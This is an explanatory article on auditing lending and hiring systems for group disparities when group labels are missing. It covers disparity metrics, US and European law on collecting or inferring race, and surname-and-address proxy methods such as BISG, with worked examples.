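# Auditing AI systems for group disparities when group membership is unknown or may not be recorded

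## What a disparity audit measures and why group labels are often missing

A disparity audit checks whether a decision system produces different results for different groups of people. The company or agency that runs the system is the auditee. The auditor takes a record of decisions (loans approved, job applicants shortlisted, benefit claims flagged), sorts the people by group and compares their outcomes. A disparity is the difference in an outcome between two groups. For example, a lender that approves 75% of applicants from one group and 55% from another has a disparity of 20 percentage points in approvals.

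Calculating disparities is simple arithmetic when every person has a group label. These audits are hard mostly because very often nobody has the labels, and sometimes the law forbids recording them.

Discrimination law covers only protected groups, which are sets of people who share a characteristic that decision-makers may not hold against them. The FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that five US financial regulators issued for their examiners, lists the characteristics for credit: race or color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and having used one's rights under consumer credit law. For housing loans, it adds family status and disability. A lender may therefore reject an applicant for a bad repayment record, but not for receiving income from public assistance.

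A lender can violate discrimination law in two main ways. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of their group. The manual's example is a card issuer that offered limits of up to $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 to those over 30. A difference in treatment that legitimate factors do not fully explain can be enough, without proof of prejudice. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another. For example, a lender that refuses all home loans under $60,000 excludes more minority applicants where their incomes are lower or the houses around them are cheaper. That gap alone does not prove a violation. The lender can defend the rule as a business necessity, but can still lose if another rule would serve the same purpose with less effect on the group.

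The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the US consumer finance regulator, removes the disparate impact theory from the main credit regulation, although the Supreme Court has recognized it under the Fair Housing Act. Auditors calculate disparities the same way whichever legal theory applies.

### Four measures on one table

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, each with a high or low credit score. We also assume, unrealistically, that the auditor knows who would have repaid.

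| Group and score | Applicants | Approved | Would repay | Would repay, and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 700 | 630 (90%) | 640 | 600 |
| A, low | 300 | 120 (40%) | 160 | 100 |
| A, all | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 800 | 700 |
| B, high | 400 | 340 (85%) | 360 | 330 |
| B, low | 600 | 210 (35%) | 240 | 195 |
| B, all | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 600 | 525 |

The plainest measure is the difference in approval rates:

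$$P(\text{approved}\mid A)-P(\text{approved}\mid B)=0.75-0.55=0.20$$

The adverse impact ratio divides where the first measure subtracts:

$$\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid B)}{P(\text{approved}\mid A)}=\frac{0.55}{0.75}=0.73$$

US hiring law has a rule of thumb for this ratio. Under the selection guidelines in the EEOC (2024) regulations (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles job discrimination), federal enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender's ratio of 0.73 is below that threshold. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on a handful of people. For example, hiring four of five people from one group and three of five from another gives a ratio of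 0.75, but one more hire from the second group would make the rates equal. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, dropped the guidelines from its own regulations after the Justice Department called them unlawful in an opinion of June 9, 2026.

The ratio depends on whether an auditor counts approvals or denials. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, studied more than 30 million US home purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. Lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White applicants. The corresponding approval rates, 72.8% and 87.9%, have a ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths test even though the Black denial rate is 2.2 times the White rate.

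The third measure looks at mistakes. Among people who would have repaid, how many did the lender wrongly turn away?

$$P(\text{denied}\mid B,\text{would repay})-P(\text{denied}\mid A,\text{would repay})=\frac{75}{600}-\frac{100}{800}=0$$

Good borrowers have the same approval rate in both groups. But the lender approved 50 of group A's 200 future defaulters (25%) and only 25 of group B's 400 (6%). Anyone who reports an error-rate gap therefore has to say whether the error is rejecting people who would repay or approving people who will default. The repayment column is also the hardest to fill in practice, because a lender observes repayment only for the people it approved.

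The approval gap and the error gaps share one form, as Elzayn, Black and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*. Each is an average of some quantity in one group minus the same average in the other, sometimes only among people who meet a condition such as "would repay". A method for estimating one of these gaps without group labels therefore usually extends to the rest.

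Fourth comes the disparity adjusted for legitimate factors. The auditor fits a regression that predicts approval from group and from whatever the lender may properly consider, here the credit score:

$$\text{approved}_i=\alpha+\beta\,B_i+\gamma\,\text{high}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $B_i$ is 1 for members of group B, $\text{high}_i$ is 1 for a high score, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is left over. The coefficient $\beta$ is the adjusted disparity. Group B's approval rate is 5 points lower in both score bands, so $\beta=-0.05$. The other 15 points of the raw gap arise because fewer members of B have high scores.

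The same lender's decisions therefore show a gap of 20 points, a failing ratio, no gap among good borrowers, and a gap of 5 points after adjustment. All four results are correct, but they are relevant to different claims. A claim of disparate impact starts from the 20-point gap and the ratio. A claim that the lender treated similar people differently needs something like the adjusted gap. A complaint that the system misjudges one group's good borrowers more often than another's would use the comparison among good borrowers.

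### What the adjustment hides and what it leaves in

The adjusted figure looks the most scientific of the four but is the easiest to get wrong. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, 2018) distinguishes two errors. The first is leaving out a factor that properly matters. In the table, 53% of A's low-score applicants would repay and only 40% of B's, so the lender may have seen something relevant that the score does not capture, and some of the 5 points may not be discrimination. The second error is including a factor that should not be there. If the auditor of the lender with the $60,000 minimum adds "asked for less than $60,000" to the regression, the disparity that the rule causes disappears from $\beta$, because the regression now controls for the rule.

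Jung's remedy is to estimate each person's risk from the available information, compare groups after controlling for that estimate alone, and then test how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. The method requires the decision-maker to have a clearly measurable goal, such as repayment, so it may not work when the goal is "a good employee".

Mortgage studies show how much a measured disparity can depend on the choice of controls. Holding income, debt and the identity of the lender fixed, García and Garriga found Black applicants 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than White applicants, but their public data contained no credit scores. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data that included credit scores and the recommendations of underwriting software, and found a remaining Black-White gap of 2 percentage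 points. The samples differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the added controls probably explain most of the difference. Bhutta and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that differential treatment now plays a limited role in denials, but they note that the differences in credit scores may themselves result from discrimination elsewhere, for instance in the labor market. Controlling for credit scores removes the effect of any such discrimination from the measured disparity, so whether to control for them depends on the purpose of the audit.

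### Removing the group from the model

Deleting the group column, a common attempt to stop a system from discriminating, prevents the most direct form of disparate treatment but does little about disparities. Suppose the invented lender switches to a rule that uses only the score, approving every applicant with a high score and denying every applicant with a low one. It now approves 70% of A and 40% of B. The gap grows from 20 points to 30 and the ratio drops to 0.57, even though the system contains no group labels.

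Government-related mortgage programs in the US use underwriting software that is not allowed to consider race or stand-ins for race, such as neighborhood. Bhutta and colleagues found that the software still recommends approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants, who on average have lower credit scores and borrow more relative to what they own. A model that is allowed to use stand-ins can also pick up group membership indirectly, because an address or a shopping history may contain much of the information that was in a deleted race column. If a company deletes that column from its records altogether, rather than only keeping it out of the model, it loses the means of noticing a disparity.

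### Why the labels are missing

The law sometimes bars organizations from collecting group labels. US lenders generally may not ask about race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, though mortgage lenders must report it. In other cases, organizations simply don't collect the labels. The US tax authority does not collect race, as Elzayn and colleagues note. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) report in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that health plans lack race data for most of their members, partly because of the cost and partly because people fear how an insurer might use it.

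People also decline to answer. Even in the mortgage data, where collection is routine, García and Garriga had a valid race or ethnicity for only about 85% of applications. Missing answers can distort the measured gap if people who don't answer fare differently from those who do. Suppose 150 of group B's 1,000 applicants in the table gave no answer, and the lender approved 30% of them. The auditor then sees 505 approvals among 850 people, a rate of 59%, and reports a gap of under 16 points when the true gap is 20.

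For some groups, there are hardly any usable records. Few lenders or employers hold data on religion or sexual orientation, and auditors can infer almost nothing about disability from a surname and address. Existing data collection can also end. According to DLA Piper's *US federal* updates, federal contractors had until September 21, 2026 to stop using the standard form on which workers reported a disability. EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the workforce demographic reports that employers file with it, which ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) described as a 60-year-old requirement on tens of thousands of private employers.

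### Whose account of the group

Even a complete set of group labels may record the wrong thing. A person's self-reported group is the one they say they belong to, their officially recorded group is the one in an administrative file, and their perceived group is the one the decision-maker thought they belonged to. These can all differ for one person, and records mix them. In US mortgage files, for example, the race listed for someone who applied in person may be the loan officer's guess based on their appearance or surname.

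The group label used in an audit should match the way the harm occurs. If a clerk gives less help to applicants whose names sound Black, the harm depends on perception. An applicant who identifies as Black but has a surname the clerk reads as Irish escapes it, so sorting applicants by self-reported group will blur the disparity. Self-reported group is the better label for the $60,000 minimum, which affects people through income and house prices regardless of how anyone perceives them. The official record is the right label when the consequence depends on the record itself, as when a program admits only people with a registered disability. In redlining, a lender avoids an area because of who lives there, so the relevant label is the neighborhood's racial makeup, and an applicant of any race can lose out. Self-report is the usual benchmark because most disparity claims concern the effect on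 a group's members, but using it to audit biased treatment is likely to introduce some error, because people's self-reported group can differ from how others perceive them.

### Calibration, conditional independence and identification

Without labels, an auditor can estimate group membership from proxies such as a surname or address. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the two to estimate the probability that a person belongs to a group, for example a 70% chance that an applicant is Black.

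Such probabilities should first be calibrated. If 200 applicants each have a group probability of 70%, then 140 of them should belong to the group, though calibration does not show which 140. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter version, in which the probability must equal the group's true share among people with each combination of proxy values. Calibration also depends on the population. Probabilities that are right for all residents of a district can be wrong for the residents who apply for mortgages, who tend to be richer.

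The second idea is conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. BISG assumes that surname and address are conditionally independent given race, which is doubtful where people of one background live close together. Estimating a disparity also requires a similar assumption about the outcome.

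In a hypothetical example, a lender has equally many applicants from two neighborhoods, North and South. According to census figures, group A makes up 80% of applicants in North and 20% in South, and the rest belong to group B. The lender approved 71% of applicants in North and 59% in South, but nobody knows which group any individual applicant belongs to.

Perhaps the lender approves 75% of group A and 55% of group B wherever they live. These rates match the data exactly, since 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 55 = 71 in North and 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 55 = 59 in South. The disparity would then be 20 points. This reading assumes the exclusion condition, which is that once true group is known, the proxy (here the neighborhood) provides no further information about the outcome.

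Alternatively, the lender may consider only the neighborhood, approving 71% of all applicants in North and 59% in South. Group A's overall rate is then 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 59 = 68.6%, and group B's is 61.4%, a disparity of 7.2 points. Approval is now independent of group given the neighborhood, rather than independent of neighborhood given the group.

The same records are consistent with both scenarios and many others. This problem differs from sampling error, which comes from chance in which people are in the data. With labels and 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 20 points has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way; with 100,000 in each group, the margin falls to 0.4 points. With more applications from North and South, an auditor could estimate the 71% and 59% figures to any precision, but disparities of 20 and 7.2 points would remain equally possible. Statisticians say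 that the disparity is not identified, meaning that records like these could not determine it at any sample size.

Kallus and colleagues proved that this is the general situation when one dataset links proxies to outcomes, another links proxies to groups, and no data link all three. The exceptions require conditions that they consider unrealistically strong, and they call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious". This applies when an auditor has only those two datasets and no defensible assumption to add. A validation sample, a small set of people whose self-reported group is known, links all three. Suppose an auditor collects the self-reported group of 500 applicants in North. Under the first story, the approval rates there would be 75% and 55% for the two groups, while under the second they would be 71% for both. If the people who answer resemble those who do not, 500 replies would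 usually be enough to tell the stories apart.

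## What the law lets an auditor collect, infer and act on

Asking 500 applicants in North which group they belong to would show which reading of the records is right, but the lender may not be allowed to ask. US law requires most lenders to ask mortgage applicants but generally forbids them to ask credit card applicants. A French lender could not classify its applicants by race at all.

The law separately governs whether an auditor may collect group data from people, whether the auditor may infer it from proxies, and whether an unequal effect alone is enough to make the audited organization liable. For example, a US card lender usually cannot ask about race but can estimate it, while in the European Union estimating someone's ethnicity requires much the same legal justification as asking them directly. A company can also be liable for a disparity it has no practical way to measure.

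### Asking about race in US lending

The main US statute on credit discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which Regulation B implements. CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction, unless an exception applies. The rule does not cover age, and lenders may ask about immigration status. An auditor of a credit card company can therefore often measure an age disparity directly while having to estimate race from the same files.

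A lender may collect otherwise barred information if a court order or an agreement with an enforcement agency requires it. The agency can be a state attorney general enforcing state law. A settlement can therefore give an auditor group labels that the lender could not have collected on its own.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) kept the general ban but created an exception for self-tests, which is the most important exception for a voluntary audit. A lender may ask about race to check its own compliance with ECOA, but it must tell people that they need not answer, that it is asking to monitor compliance, that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer, and, where relevant, that it will fill in some missing answers from surname or appearance.

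Suppose a card issuer writes to 2,000 recent applicants and 800 reply, 400 from each of two groups. If it approved 75% of one group's respondents and 55% of the other's, the gap is 20 points with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{400}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{400}}\approx 6.5\text{ points.}$$

That is precise enough to be useful, provided the 1,200 people who did not reply resemble the 800 who did.

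A self-test can also be privileged, meaning that regulators and applicants cannot obtain the results for use in an ECOA case. CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* limits the privilege to tests that produce information the lender could not derive from its existing files. Surveys of applicants qualify, as do fictitious applicants sent to apply for loans, but statistical analysis of existing loan files does not. A BISG analysis of past decisions almost certainly falls outside the privilege, because the surnames and addresses it uses are already in those files. If a self-test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege.

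A lender keeps the privilege if it shares results with an outside auditor working for it, but loses it if it voluntarily discloses any part of them to the public, an applicant or a government agency. A lender that wants outsiders to trust its audit therefore has to give up the protection that may have persuaded it to run the audit. The privilege also does not apply in a lawsuit brought only under state law.

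A self-test has to be designed to check compliance with ECOA, and under the 2026 amendment to Regulation B, described below, the CFPB holds that unequal effects alone cannot violate ECOA. On a strict reading, a survey meant only to measure unequal effects no longer qualifies as a self-test, even if a state law prohibits those effects. The lender would then lose both the privilege and the permission to ask. A cautious lender would design the survey to look for disparate treatment as well, for example by comparing how it treated applicants with similar credit records.

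### Lenders that have to ask

For mortgages, by contrast, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires the lenders it covers to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Lenders that no longer have to report may, in several situations, keep collecting the data for up to five years after they last reported.

Congress ordered a similar system for small-business loans in 2010, but it has not yet produced usable data. The CFPB narrowed its rule on May 1, 2026, dropping merchant cash advances, agricultural loans and very small loans. It also removed the fields for loan prices and reasons for denial, the question about LGBTQIA+ ownership, and the detailed breakdown of racial and ethnic categories. Lenders still covered have until January 1, 2028 to comply.

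These cuts will limit what an auditor can find. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from each of two groups but charges one group 9% interest and the other 12%, the reported data will show no disparity. Nor will the data show a gap between Vietnamese-owned and Indian-owned businesses, because both will be reported in a single Asian category.

### Inferring race in US lending

Regulation B contains no general rule on estimating race from a name and address. Its ban concerns questions put to applicants, and the self-test notice anticipates that a lender may use surnames to fill in missing information. Federal regulators have relied on such estimates in enforcement cases. But none of this expressly permits the practice. In late 2025, commenters on the proposed amendment to Regulation B asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep using proxy analysis to check their compliance. The CFPB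 declined when it issued the final rule in April 2026, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on compliance with other laws.

Most US lenders can probably continue estimating race for audits, with two precautions. They should keep the group probabilities away from the staff and systems that decide applications, because using an estimated race in a decision is disparate treatment, just like using a recorded one. They should also write down the purpose of the analysis before running it.

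### Does an unequal effect alone break the law?

From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The final rule that the CFPB published on April 22, 2026, effective July 21, replaced that statement with its opposite. Under the new rule, a neutral-looking criterion no longer violates the regulation because of its effects alone, but lenders still may not use one as a deliberate stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

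The CFPB's main argument rests on ECOA's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act meets the wording requirement because it prohibits acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA only makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a listed characteristic. The Federal Reserve relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote the 1977 regulation, but the CFPB considers those reports too weak to establish a kind of liability that the text lacks. The CFPB also argues that the threat of liability pushes lenders to think about race when they set their policies, which could violate the Constitution, and discourages new lending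 models, including AI models.

Opponents dispute this reading of the text. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact. ECOA followed three years later, and a 1976 Senate report on amendments to it cited *Griggs* as a guide. The National Association of Consumer Advocates also complained, in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), that the agency could not give one concrete example of the harms it wanted to prevent.

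A second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, is central to the dispute over ECOA. Like ECOA, it prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects, but the Supreme Court read it to cover disparate impact. Opponents of the CFPB's position see no reason to read ECOA differently. The CFPB answers that the housing section is accompanied by an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. ECOA's exemptions, such as the one that lets credit-scoring systems consider age, instead excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one exemption, which Congress added to the Fair Housing Act after passing the original law.

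The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, with little analysis of the text, and two others have assumed, without deciding, that ECOA allows them. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA and ask the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

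Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB did a poor cost-benefit analysis and responded inadequately to public comments, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. According to NCLC, the suit did not ask for a temporary block, and the rule took effect while the case continued. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reported that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. The first case was still open then, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the new one as widening an ongoing battle.

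If a court strikes the rule down, lenders that followed it can still invoke ECOA's defense for good-faith reliance on official CFPB rules. The defense does not extend to claims under other laws.

### The liability that remains

The Fair Housing Act still supports disparate impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but the Supreme Court relied on the statute when it allowed these claims in 2015, and the department cannot change the statute. Unlike ECOA, the Act does not cover age or income from public assistance, so the federal grounds for challenging a mortgage rule are now much weaker if it disadvantages older applicants than if it disadvantages Black applicants.

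State law matters most for cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC finds credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, though not all of them cover unequal effects. It lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders by letter that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A national lender therefore still has good reason to measure disparities, although its federal examiners are less likely to ask about them. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, notes that the federal regulator of national banks has removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair lending examinations.

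Congress left the Federal Reserve in charge of ECOA rules for certain car dealers. The Federal Reserve has its own version of Regulation B for them, which the CFPB's amendment does not change.

### Acting on the result

Calculating a disparity changes nobody's application. The legal risk comes from what the company does next.

The lender from the previous section refuses home loans under $60,000. If an audit showed that this minimum excludes far more of group B than of group A, lowering it to $40,000 for group B only would be disparate treatment. Disparate impact law has traditionally encouraged changes like lowering it for everybody, but the CFPB thinks a lender that picks even a neutral rule because of its racial results may be making a decision on the basis of race.

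The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored high enough to be promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give all groups a fair chance.

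That distinction suggests that a company auditing an automated system is on safer ground if it compares alternative rules before deployment, chooses one that serves the business purpose about as well with a smaller disparity, applies it to everyone and records why. Reversing individual decisions afterwards to improve the group averages is much riskier. It is uncertain how far courts will apply *Ricci* to lending.

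### Hiring tools in New York City

US employers may generally ask applicants for their race and sex, and many do so on a voluntary form kept apart from the application. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, expressly provides for disparate impact claims. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact liability wherever they can, but it did not amend Title VII, and workers can still sue.

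New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates each group's adverse impact ratio from the rates at which groups are selected or score above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability. The law sets no passing score.

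The city's guidance bars auditors from using inferred or imputed demographic data in these calculations. They have to use actual records of candidates' groups. If there are too few records, they can use test data, but the summary has to include an explanation. The summary also has to include the number of candidates the auditor left out because their group was unknown.

The ban on guessing people's race avoids errors from wrong guesses, but missing answers can still distort the audit. Suppose a tool screens 300 White and 300 Black candidates. All the White candidates state their race, and the tool passes 150 of them, or 50%. Only 200 of the Black candidates state theirs, and the tool passes 84 of those, or 42%. The published ratio is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, above the four-fifths mark. If the tool passed just 30 of the 100 Black candidates who left the question blank, the true pass rate for Black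 candidates is 114/300, or 38%, and the true ratio is 0.76. A reader of the summary would see that 100 people were missing but could not tell whether leaving them out raised or lowered the ratio.

An employer can still run a separate analysis using proxies, since the city's restriction applies only to the legally required audit. Anyone judging a published audit should first check how many candidates' group membership is unknown, because a ratio that leaves out a third of candidates is weak evidence on its own.

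### The European Union

EU law strictly limits the collection of group data and is comparatively firm on liability. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, even without proof of intent, unless the company can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice applied these principles to a complaint by a non-Roma woman against a power company in Bulgaria, which had hung its electricity meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them.

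Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some group disparities hard to measure. It prohibits the use of personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership, or data on health or sexual orientation, unless an exemption applies. The most relevant exemptions are explicit consent, a law that serves a substantial public interest, and research or statistics that have a basis in law. Consent is an uncertain basis for an employer, because a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. Article 9 doesn't cover sex or age, so auditing for them requires only an ordinary legal basis.

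The prohibition also covers group membership inferred from proxies. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online. It held that publishing the name of someone's partner counts as handling sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. An auditor who gives each applicant a 70% probability of belonging to an ethnic group should therefore assume that Article 9 applies, even though three in ten of those guesses would be wrong. Comparing approval rates between neighborhoods, without labeling any individual, is probably easier to defend, but as the example of North and South showed, it does not determine the disparity between groups.

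Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring and for scoring people's credit, use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They also have to secure the sensitive data, limit who can see them, record why they were needed, and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended.

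The provision is of limited use to auditors because it covers only providers, meaning the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. A bank that only uses a scoring model it bought cannot rely on the provision. The provision also bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. An outside auditor working on the provider's own systems might qualify as the provider's agent, but the text is unclear on this.

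In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening these limits in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 4a would replace Article 10(5) and extend the permission to companies that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The proposal would also change "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and postpone the Act's main high-risk obligations, originally due to apply from August 2026. An audit plan should cite the version in force on the day the data are collected, because whether a bank may run the audit can depend on the version.

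### France and the United Kingdom

France adds a constitutional limit. In 2007 its Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have made studies of diversity and discrimination easier. The Council held that such studies may use objective facts but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. French researchers therefore use nationality, place of birth and parents' place of birth. The French data protection authority opposes a national system of ethnic categories but has accepted, under certain conditions, the analysis of first names and surnames to detect discrimination. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) would be hard to build in France in any case, because it needs census counts by race for each area, which France does not publish.

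The rules are more permissive in the UK. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, and the Data Protection Act 2018 has a condition for equality monitoring. It lets an organization use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to review whether people receive equal treatment, as long as the data isn't used for decisions about particular individuals and its use is unlikely to cause substantial damage or distress. People can demand in writing that the organization stop using their data. The UK regulator's guidance treats a deliberate guess about someone's ethnicity as sensitive data, whether or not the guess is accurate, so an auditor must meet the same condition to use proxies. The condition gives auditors a legal basis for asking people their ethnicity, and the UK census provides data for estimating it.

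| Place and setting | Ask people their group? | Infer it from proxies? | Can an unequal effect alone create liability? | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | Required of covered lenders | No express ban or permission | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act; the CFPB denies it under ECOA | July 21, 2026 |
| US cards, car and personal loans | Only under an exception, such as a self-test or court order | No express ban or permission | Under some state laws; the CFPB denies it under ECOA | July 21, 2026 |
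| US small-business loans | Required of covered lenders from January 1, 2028 | No express ban or permission | Under some state laws; the CFPB denies it under ECOA | May 1 and July 21, 2026 |
| New York City hiring tools | Yes, if answers are voluntary | Not in the required audit | Yes, under Title VII | July 2023 |
| European Union | For ethnicity, only under a GDPR exemption or the AI Act's bias provision | Same limits as asking | Yes, unless justified | AI Act 2024; changes proposed November 2025 |
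| France | Not race or ethnicity as such; birthplace and nationality are possible | Names only under conditions, without ethnic categories | Yes, unless justified | Ruling of November 2007 |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for equality monitoring with safeguards | Same conditions as asking | Yes, unless justified | Acts of 2010 and 2018 |

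## Estimating race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and how often this fails

A card lender that may not ask applicants about race can estimate it from their names and addresses. Surnames are most informative for Hispanic and Asian applicants, while neighborhoods help more with Black and White applicants, who share many surnames. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers led by Marc Elliott published in 2009, combines the two. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) compares these methods on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had stated their race. The correlation between the estimated probability of being Black and the stated race was 0.40 using surname alone, 0.58 using neighborhood alone and 0.70 using BISG. For Hispanic applicants, the correlation was 0.78 using surname alone and rose only to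 0.81 using BISG.

### Combining a surname with an address

The auditor starts by looking up the applicant's surname in a Census Bureau table. For every surname that at least 100 people hold, the table lists the percentage of holders in each of six groups: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. Hispanic people of any race count only as Hispanic. The auditor then geocodes the address, which means matching it to a census area, and finds what fraction of each group's national population lives there. Bayes' rule combines the two:

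$$w_r=P(g\mid r)\times P(r\mid s),\qquad P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{w_r}{\sum_k w_k}$$

$P(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to group $r$, and $P(g\mid r)$ is the share of group $r$ that lives in area $g$. Dividing each group's product, $w_r$, by the sum of all the products makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

The CFPB illustrates the calculation with someone named Smith who lives in California. It uses surname figures from the 2000 census and adult population figures from 2010. A real audit would use a much smaller area than a state.

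| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Group probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
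| Total | 100% | | 8.06% | 100% |

The probability of being Black falls from 22.2% to 16.6% because California has about 12% of American adults but only 6% of Black adults. A smaller area can change the result much more. Suppose this Smith lives in a neighborhood that is 60% Black, 30% White and 10% Hispanic. In the same census figures, 11.7% of adults nationwide are Black, so the neighborhood has 5.1 times the national share of Black residents and less than half the national share of White ones. The same arithmetic gives a 77% probability that this Smith is Black.

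The multiplication is valid only if surname and location are independent given race. A Black person named Smith, for example, has to be as likely to live in California as any other Black American. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that relatives with the same surname often live near each other, which breaks the assumption. Broad racial categories break it too. If two neighborhoods are each 30% Asian, but the Asian residents are Korean in one and Vietnamese in the other, BISG gives a resident named Park the same probability of being Asian in both. Because Park is a common Korean surname and a rare Vietnamese one, that probability is too low in the Korean neighborhood and too high in the Vietnamese one.

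### Adding a first name

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) also multiplies by $P(f\mid r)$, the share of group $r$ with first name $f$. Suppose our Californian Smith has a hypothetical first name shared by 30 in every 10,000 Black Americans, 3 in 10,000 White Americans and 5 in 10,000 people in each of the other groups. Multiplying these rates by the products in the table gives 1.34 × 30 = 40.2 for Black, 5.80 × 3 = 17.4 for White and 0.92 × 5 = 4.6 for the other four groups together. The probability of being Black is then 40.2/62.2, or 65%, up from 16.6%. A first name equally common in every group would leave the probabilities unchanged.

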